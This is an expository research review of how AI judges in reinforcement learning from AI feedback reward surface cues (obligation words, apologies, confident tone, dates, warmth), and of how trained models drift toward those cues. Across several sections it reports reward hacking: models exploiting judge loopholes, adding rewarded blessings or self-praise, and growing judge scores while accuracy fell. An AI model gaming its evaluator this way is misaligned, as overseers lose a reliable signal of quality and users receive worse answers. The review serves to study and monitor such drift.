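The judge's prompt lists fifteen aspects of argument quality, but only the overall verdict counts towards the score. The prompt tells the judge to ignore length and style beyond what those aspects require, though some of them concern style, such as clarity, emotional appeal and whether the tone suits the issue.

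Before training, the judge agreed fairly well with people. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments with crowdsourced quality ratings, and it left a third of the pairs unresolved. When it gave the same verdict with the arguments in either order, it chose the argument that people rated higher 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where people's preference was strongest.

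### The style that scored well

The model went through the prompts twice, and the researchers compared its arguments on the second pass with those on the first. Its use of words of obligation rose by 1.01 standard deviations, but by only 0.26 after controlling for length. Sentences became shorter, and words that introduce a reason or a concession became less common. The table shows the percentage change in some of these words under each framework.

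| Words | Care ethics | Kantian | Social contract | Utilitarian | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| must, should | +49 | +24 | +39 | +34 | +36 |
| though, although | −24 | −11 | −36 | −39 | −14 |
| even if, no matter | −50 | −42 | −33 | −30 | −30 |
| can, may, might | +27 | −13 | +12 | +26 | +22 |

The model seems to have learned a style of arguing rather than an ethical doctrine, since 86% of the features moved in the same direction under all five frameworks. Its Kantian arguments used fewer Kantian terms than before training. The style didn't come from the novels, because a model trained on invented dilemmas picked up most of it at nearly full strength.

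Among the eight arguments for a prompt, those with more words of obligation tended to score higher, and no other feature of the new style was more strongly associated with the score. Of the features clearly associated with the score, 82% changed in the direction the judge rewarded. Bullet points became more common even though arguments with more of them scored slightly lower, so the scores don't explain every change in style.

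It is harder to say whether the new style made the arguments worse. Changing "should" to "must" makes a claim stronger, and a sentence that starts with "although" often acknowledges a competing duty. The trained model may have stopped addressing such duties, or it may have answered the objections in other words. Word counts can't distinguish between these possibilities, and no people rated the trained model's arguments.

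### Firmer verdicts without better judgment

The researchers then tested the model on three outside benchmarks. For comparison, they gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, either random ones or ones chosen to discourage the fault in question. All figures are percentages, and lower is better except for the fables.

| Test | Before training | After training | Random examples | Chosen examples |
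|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not comparable | not comparable |

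Training more than halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options, but the model took the narrator's side as often as before. Its accuracy on fables fell by about 3 points. Random examples made verdicts even more stable than training did, but they also led the model to accept the user's framing in four fifths of cases. Stable verdicts are therefore weak evidence of good moral judgment.

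The increase in accepting the user's framing is small, and the model graded its own replies. With a larger Gemma model as the grader, the rate also rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two graders' rates differ so much that only the direction of the change is credible.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes its premises from the easiest source, usually the prompt. For instance, if someone asks how to make their sister apologise for missing a wedding, such a model could give firm instructions without addressing whether the sister owes an apology. This explanation is plausible but untested.

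Any further training could also have caused the loss of accuracy on fables. The researchers did not test this by training the model on the same prompts with an unrelated reward. They used one small model and ran each setting once. Two variants, one with the invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, produced similar gains in consistency and slightly more siding with the narrator. The broad pattern is therefore probably not a chance result of one run, but it may not hold for larger models.

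The judge and the model shared the same weights in every run, so it is unclear whether a separate judge would have favoured the same style. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to reward moral reasoning, but does not validate that judge against human moral judgments.

Because the judge shared weights with the model being trained, training also changed the judge. It agreed with people about 82% of the time both before and after training on the human-written pairs it could resolve both times. But the share of all pairs it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Checking only its agreement with people, or whether the model's own moral verdicts were consistent, would not have revealed this increase.

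### Why the arguments grew longer despite the penalty

The model's answers grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. Within each group of eight, the penalty worked as intended, offsetting the judge's clear preference for longer arguments so that they scored very slightly lower.

The penalty depends only on an argument's length relative to the other seven. Suppose the eight arguments average 780 words and one has 860. If all of them become 300 words longer, that argument has 1,160 words but is still 80 above the average, so its penalty is the same.

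This explains why the penalty didn't stop the growth, but not what caused it. The covariance formula predicts almost no growth here, because length and score were nearly unrelated within each group. The cause must be something the formula leaves out. Learning to use more words of obligation may have made all eight arguments longer at once, since those words tended to appear in longer answers.

The training method may also have contributed. The researchers trained only the visible answer, to avoid distorting the model's private reasoning, so the model's only direct way to say more was to lengthen the answer. The reasoning shrank from 392 words to 265. When they trained both, the answers grew by only 17% and the reasoning grew by 47%.

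A penalty based on the starting model's average length would discourage this kind of growth, but it would also penalise arguments that need the extra words.

### Drift in other kinds of training

Studies outside ethics have found similar changes. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with a GPT-5 judge wrote answers 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), training against a small Qwen judge led to long, repetitive and excessively polite dialogue. Adding a length-based reward led the model to exploit other weaknesses. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was not used in training, was harder to fool.

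A judge can also encourage a worse style by applying an incomplete rubric correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model on medical questions, using a fairly accurate judge with a rubric for each question. Three leading models compared its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or disclaimer. A rubric for ethical advice that gives credit for each interest mentioned could easily have the same effect.

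A rewarded style can also spread to contexts where nobody rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The company traced this increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers with these words. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the reward, so this may not be a case of AI feedback.

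Some of the typical style of AI writing has causes other than a judge's rewards. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the base and tuned versions diverged from its baseline by about the same amount. To find out what a judge's rewards changed, a team should compare the trained model with the model it started from, not with human writing.

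### How to monitor for drift

A team can start before training by checking which cues its model already produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied maths judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket. They predicted which of these a model would exploit first from

exposure = how often the starting model produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

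In all 12 of the researchers' main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's most frequent error was the first exploited in only 6 of those runs. The researchers had planted the patterns in the starting model, so ordinary training may be less predictable. Still, a judge's strong bias towards quotations from scripture may matter less than a mild bias towards the word "must" if the model hardly ever quotes scripture.

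Cues that often appear in good answers are also worth watching for early. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's scores for answers that contained a particular cue. On health questions, their small Qwen model began to exploit a bonus for blessings at about step 68, and one for self-praise at about step 460. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, while self-praise was rarer in good answers. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

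During training, the team can repeat these checks at regular intervals:

- **Style:** Have each version of the model answer the same prompts, and track length, sentence length, lists, and words of obligation, concession and apology. *Creative Priming* (2026) also tracks function words such as "the" and "of", which depend more on style than on topic.
- **Rewarded features:** Among answers to the same prompt, find out which features go with higher scores. Both the DeepMind and OpenAI teams did this.
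- **A second judge:** Have a stronger judge that plays no part in training grade the same answers, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), and have people grade a sample in case the judges share a bias.
- **Correctness:** Test whether verdicts are right separately from whether they are consistent.
- **Other settings:** Include prompts unlike those in training, to see whether the style has spread.

A rising score from the training judge does not show that a model is improving. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only when the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic won by writing long critiques, which the judge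 favoured.

Reading answers one at a time can also miss a gradual change. In tests by Wang and colleagues, monitors that looked at each training step in isolation missed three of six cases of exploitation. An AI agent that compared early answers with later ones found all six.

Correcting a learned style quickly also matters, because the style can pass from one model to the next. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the habit.

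## Mistaken values or correlates of approval

The best way to correct a judge depends partly on why a cue sways it. Suppose a judge rates the chemtrail tweets as safer when they open with an apology. If it learned in training that remorse makes up for harm, the team should change the principles it trains on. If apologies just happened to be common in approved answers, the team should remove that correlation from the training data. If the judge uses the apology as a clue because it can't tell what the reply contains, a clearer question or a more capable judge would help more.

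### Three explanations

According to the mistaken-value explanation, the judge's standard counts the cue as good in itself, so the judge would rate the apologetic tweets higher even if it had a complete and accurate account of their effects.

According to the correlate explanation, the judge can apply a standard that gives the cue no weight, and does so when asked directly about the content. The cue still shifts its overall verdict because the cue and approval were correlated in training.

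According to the evidence explanation, the cue helps the judge estimate something it can't read directly from the text, but has no value in itself. For example, someone who knows little about a drug might sensibly trust dosage advice more if it names a source.

A judge's "standard" here means a pattern in its verdicts, not a conviction. A judge that always rewards apologies may have a mistaken standard that values them, or it may be using them as a correlate of approval. The distinction matters only when the prompt, the texts or the training changes, because the judge's verdicts would then depend on which explanation is correct. A team needs to know how such changes would affect the verdicts in order to correct the judge.

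Let x be the judge's reading of how safe a reply's content is. Under both the mistaken-value and the correlate explanations,

score with the cue = x + w,

where w is a bonus for the cue. The formula is the same whether the bonus comes from the judge's standard or is left over from training, so a single verdict can't separate the two.

If the judge uses the cue as evidence, the bonus depends on how well it can read the content. Suppose that replies with the cue are b points safer on average, that safety varies around each average with variance τ², and that the judge's reading has an error variance of σ². With normal distributions, the best estimate gives the cue a bonus of

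w = b × σ² / (σ² + τ²).

The bonus is half of b when the error variance equals the real variance, a tenth of b when the error variance is one ninth of the real variance, and zero when the reading is perfect.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Mistaken value | Correlate of approval | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge to ignore the cue | A vague warning changes little, but a narrower question works | The effect shrinks most where the judge can check the content | The effect shrinks, and accuracy falls on unclear texts |
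| Increase the difference in content | The cue decides fewer verdicts | The cue decides fewer verdicts | The cue decides fewer verdicts, and none when the content is plain |
| Compare judges | Most lean the same way | Some may lean opposite ways | All lean the same way, and better readers lean less |
| Ask whether the cue should count | Yes | No | Only if the content is unclear |

If a judge mistakenly values tone itself, a vague warning not to be misled by tone does little, because by the judge's standard the tone isn't misleading. A narrower question, such as whether the reply contains usable instructions, should help both in that case and when the judge has only learned that tone correlates with approval. An improvement from the narrower question therefore doesn't show which problem the judge has.

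Varying the size of the difference in content is also less informative than varying how clear the content is, because a fixed bonus, whatever its source, can outweigh only a small difference. If two copies of the same tweets differ only in an apology, a judge can see that their content is the same. A judge that used the apology only as evidence would call a tie, while one with a built-in bonus for apologies would choose the apologetic copy.

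The predictions about different judges assume that developers teach roughly similar values but use different training data. What a cue indicates depends on the texts being graded, so judges that grade the same texts should at least agree on whether it counts for or against a text. The last row of the table assumes that the judge accurately reports how it reaches its verdicts, which is often doubtful.

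### Instructions to ignore the cue

Zhou and colleagues' content-only prompt removed most of the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini. The judge could evidently assess those replies well enough without the cue, which counts against the evidence explanation in that case but leaves the other two explanations open.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested similar instructions on student work. They wrote good answers to 60 maths, programming and essay questions, then rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the answers from 1 to 10 after being told not to penalise writing style or informal language.

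On essays, informal language still lowered scores by an average of 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. On maths and programming, no type of rewrite lowered scores by more than 0.40 points. If the models valued formal English for its own sake, they should have marked down the maths answers too, unless they valued it only in essays. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate slang with poor-quality text, which would make formal English a correlate of approval rather than something the models value in itself.

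The study used only 20 essay questions, and no one rated the rewritten essays to check that the arguments were still as good. Slang can make an argument less precise, so some of the penalty may be fair. The study also had no run without the instructions, so the instructions may have reduced a penalty that would otherwise have been larger.

### Clear and unclear content

GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic version of the same text. This is hard to explain as a reasonable use of evidence, unless the model compared the texts carelessly.

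Judges' preference for direct wording over hedging seems to need two explanations. GPT-4o-mini preferred direct wording even when Datta and Baitalik gave it the right answer, which looks like either a learned preference or a result of direct wording being closer to the reference answer. Lee and colleagues tested judges without a reference answer, and those judges had some reason to treat a writer's doubt as evidence of error.

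Peer reviewers can't rerun a paper's experiments while reading it. In *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. It produced a more confident and a less confident version of each paper, which were meant to make the same scientific claims. Reviewing models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently favoured the confident versions. Differences between native and non-native academic style had a smaller effect that varied by model.

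In ordinary papers, cautious wording may well indicate weaker results, so the reviewers might have been relying on reasonable evidence that the rewriting made unreliable. The result may also have more to do with hedging than with confidence, since the comparison is mostly between ordinary and heavily hedged papers. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6.

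Length looks more like a tie-breaker than a strong value. The judges that Soumik tested differed on padding but nearly always chose a complete answer over a cut one. These results don't show whether length is a weak value or a correlate of approval.

### Comparing judges

Some cues sway judges in opposite directions. Command R penalised apologies that most other judges rewarded, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded invented citations that newer judges penalised. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that judges often rely more on statistical correlations than on the concept of safety.

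The size of the effects doesn't support that conclusion by itself, since a judge with a mistaken value could shift just as much. The opposite leanings are better evidence, although the companies might have taught their models different values.

Training can also enlarge a slight preference among human raters. The model may have learned a correlate of the raters' approval, or the raters may have passed on a mistaken value. Tracing a preference to human raters therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

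### Whether a judge's reasons are the real ones

*The Judge Who Never Admits* shows why asking a judge about a cue is a weak test. The study gave six judges pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts. It labelled one text in each pair as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. The judges had to choose one text from each pair and give a short reason.

Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices on the factual questions by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer had the newer date, but the date appeared in none of its reasons. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

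A recent date is reasonable evidence that a factual answer is up to date, and these two judges may have used it that way. It is much weaker evidence of a story's quality. Yet their choices on the creative texts still shifted by 31 and 29 points, while Gemma's reasons never mentioned the date and only 5% of Qwen's did. This pattern fits a correlate of approval better than a mistaken value. However, the explanations were short, so omitting the date doesn't show that the judges would deny it should count, and the prompt didn't ask them whether it should.

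*Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026) studies whether the reasons a judge gives change when the evidence stays the same. In most of its experiments, the same model wrote two equivalent summaries of a document. Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared the summaries first without labels, then with true, false or uninformative labels about who wrote each one. If a judge's explanation changes when labels are added, something other than the summaries has influenced it.

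The explanations did change, even when the verdict stayed the same. The size of the change is hard to interpret. The study defines the distance between two explanations as

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

where the cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts. It reports distances of about 0.75 to 0.81. Under this formula, the similarity would have to be below −0.5, which would be very odd for two explanations about the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed. A new label also changes the prompt, which could alter some wording without changing the real reason for the verdict.

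The more convincing evidence comes from a test in which judges evaluated summaries with false labels, then saw the true labels and could revise their verdicts. Under a standard prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. When they instead had to quote evidence and write notes on each summary first, then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5% to 22%.

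Some of that improvement comes from ties, which the judges almost never declared under the standard prompt but declared in 82% to 94% of cases when they wrote notes first. A tie was a sensible verdict on equivalent summaries, and it left less room for the labels to affect the verdict.

The same method nearly removed the effect of confident wording. The effect was larger than under the standard prompt when judges were told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency without first fixing the evidence. A judge can apparently treat an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy or fluency and then give that quality as its reason. The study reports no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, so larger models that judge ethics may behave differently.

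Changing the feature named as decisive in a judge's explanation is a better check than asking for reasons. If the explanation is that a reply was preferred because it left out a dangerous step, an evaluator can put that step back and see whether the verdict changes.

### Moral content and other kinds of good

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One simple explanation for the influence of surface cues is that the model represents every kind of "good" in the same way, so it would judge polished or pleasant text to be morally better.

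In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at four different prices. Human ratings of morality and grammar in the first set correlated at only 0.05.

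The table gives correlations for some of the models. A perfect grammar rater would have a correlation near 1 in the first column and near 0 in the second.

| Model | Grammar rating and human grammar rating | Grammar rating and human moral rating | Price rating and real price | Price rating and human moral rating | Moral rating and human grammar rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
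| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

Moral content distorted many of the grammar and price ratings. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. But moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price, which is the opposite of what we would expect if surface cues swayed moral judgments.

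To find the source of the confusion, Cho and colleagues computed a "moral direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on sentences about bad actions from its average on sentences about good ones. Changing activations along this direction improved some of the grammar and price ratings. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

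This suggests moral information interfered with the other ratings, but the intervention reversed that information rather than removing it. One might expect this to turn an unearned bonus for good deeds into an unearned penalty. The improvement could mean the direction captured only part of the moral information, or that later layers compensated. Choosing the best layer also makes the effect look larger.

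The overlap also appeared in base models, so training on human approval isn't necessary for it. Correlates that come from ordinary text could contribute to it. Unusual wording doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because it remained among sentences that were about equally predictable to the model.

The harm ratings are some evidence against the judges having a general mistaken value that polished text is morally better. Polish could still affect ratings in harder cases, since bad grammar is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of something as clearly harmful as selling fake cancer medicine. The study also didn't test apologies, warmth or confidence. It does suggest the reverse risk, that a judge scoring harm and writing quality together may mark down the writing of a harmful reply.

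### Shared machinery for moral judgments

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters for parts that deal specifically with morality. Their November study uses 227 pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. Other pairs concern etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence, such as greeting versus avoiding the host of a party. Five annotators checked which standard each pair involved.

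The researchers focused on attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words into the processing of later ones. They ran the worse phrase through the model but copied in one head's output from the better phrase, then measured how far the answer moved towards words like "right" and "good". Since some pairs move every head's effect up or down, they calculated each head's share:

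share of a head = size of its effect / total size of all heads' effects.

Ten attention heads in each model had already been picked because they seemed most specific to morality. They accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Disabling them reduced the models' preference for the better phrase about as much for etiquette or prudence as for morality. It also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in a separate ethics benchmark, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

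The team also studied features, recurring patterns that a second program extracts from a model's activations. The features that had seemed moral mostly detected the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" as to a real moral question, and they barely responded to moral phrases without the word. If such a feature became active in an ethics judge, a researcher couldn't conclude that the judge was weighing a moral reason, because the feature might be responding to the word in the judge's rubric.

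Some of the models' processing is specific to morality. In 81% to 92% of cases, the models could identify which moral standard a phrase involved. Weakening or swapping the information about the moral standard reduced the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested, and had less or no effect on other pairs.

The same components help produce many kinds of "good" and "bad", so a pleasant tone could affect a moral verdict. But shared components can still keep different kinds of evaluation separate, and Liga and colleagues didn't vary tone, so their results don't show that it has this effect. Their models also completed short phrases rather than grading full replies, so the results don't show how a large judge model follows a rubric.

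### A direction for bias

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studied judges more directly. Seven models scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without cues such as tone, citations and claims about other reviewers' opinions. Most of the questions were about facts or reasoning rather than ethics.

Unfavourable cues lowered scores much more than favourable ones raised them. With Llama 3.1 8B, a note that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points on average. A note that most found it helpful also lowered scores, though by less, which is hard to explain if the model simply treats popular answers as better.

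The team examined three of the judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. To find what a cue changed inside a judge, they compared

change = activations with the cue − activations without it.

They kept only cases where the score shifted at least two points in the expected direction. In one method, they used the typical change in activations across these cases as the "bias direction" for that cue. Adding this direction to the activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an altered answer mostly restored the original score. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

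The direction also helped predict which answers would lose points on three benchmarks that the team hadn't used to find it. The prediction had an AUC of 0.82, which means that, given one answer whose score the cue lowered and one whose score it didn't, it would identify the lowered one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read only the text had an AUC of 0.63.

Because the researchers selected cases where the score moved, part of the direction may represent a low score, which would explain why it can change scores and predict drops. They tested this by using one cue's direction for another cue, which reduced the effect to about 40% to 50% of its original size. The directions are therefore partly specific to each cue, but they overlap substantially.

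Xu and colleagues say that the direction is sufficient to control scores, but they don't claim that judges normally use it. Their finding doesn't favour any of the three explanations, since a mistaken value, a correlate and a use of evidence would all have to change the judge's activations somehow. It would be more informative to find the direction for an apology, add it to the activations for a plain reply, and ask the judge what the reply contains. If only the safety score changed, the apology would be acting as a bonus. If the judge also became less likely to report the harmful content, the apology would be affecting how it read the reply.

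### Which cues fit which explanation

Mistaken values are most plausible as an explanation where people have written a preference for the cue into a principle or rubric. For example, one of Bai and colleagues' principles combined politeness with harmlessness, and rubrics for supportiveness can reward agreement. A judge might learn from these that kindness offsets harm. But some values about tone are sound, and most people think remorse matters when judging a person.

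The case that the judges respond to correlates of approval is strongest for apologies before harmful content. Apologies used to accompany most refusals. Offers of help are just as polite but less specific to refusals, and they had little effect, which is hard to explain if the judges valued courtesy for its own sake.

When a judge can't check a claim, some of its judgments are best explained by its use of surface cues as evidence. Dates, sources and a writer's confidence can all be informative in ordinary text, but a judge may give them too much weight or fail to detect that someone has faked them.

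| Cue | Best fit so far | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and refusal before harmful content | Correlate | No one has separated the regret from the refusal |
| Remorse of a person in a story | A value, possibly a sound one | Remorse is also evidence about later conduct |
| Hedging when the judge knows the answer | Correlate | The plain version may match the reference answer better |
| Hedging when it doesn't know | Evidence | A learned dislike of hedges would look similar |
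| Recent date on a factual answer | Evidence | The same judges favour newer labels on creative texts |
| Slang in essays | Correlate | The rewriting may have weakened the arguments |
| Invented citations | Unclear | Judges lean both ways, and the tests ask different questions |
| Warmth in a reply rated for harm | Unclear | No direct test |

### How to decide the unclear cases

A first experiment could vary both the warmth of a reply and how easy its harmful instructions are to recognise. Researchers would take harmful replies with plain instructions, write a second version of each in which the same instructions are harder to recognise, and add warmth to half of each group. In separate calls, the judge would estimate whether each reply contains usable instructions and rate its safety. People would answer the same questions.

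If the judge uses warmth as evidence of what a reply contains, warmth should change the safety rating by changing the judge's estimate of the content, mainly in the obscure replies. If warmth is a mistaken value or a correlate of approval, it should change the safety rating even when the judge has identified the instructions correctly.

To test whether a judge values concern in itself or responds to familiar warm phrases, the researchers could replace the reply with a neutral description, such as "The writer expresses concern for the user and then explains how to make the poison." The judge should still give credit for the concern if it values concern in itself, but should mostly stop if it was responding to the phrases. The test is imperfect because training could also have linked approval to the idea of concern, not just to its usual wording.

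The most direct test would be to train three copies of an open model on the same preference data, changing only whether the approved answers are warm 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. If the copies' preference for warmth changed with these proportions, they would have learned warmth as a correlate of approval; if it stayed the same, it would have to come from something the copies share, such as the base model.

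Researchers could train one more copy on the balanced data and explicitly teach it that warmth makes up for harm. Its results on the other tests would show what a real mistaken value looks like, so researchers could compare an existing judge's results with them.
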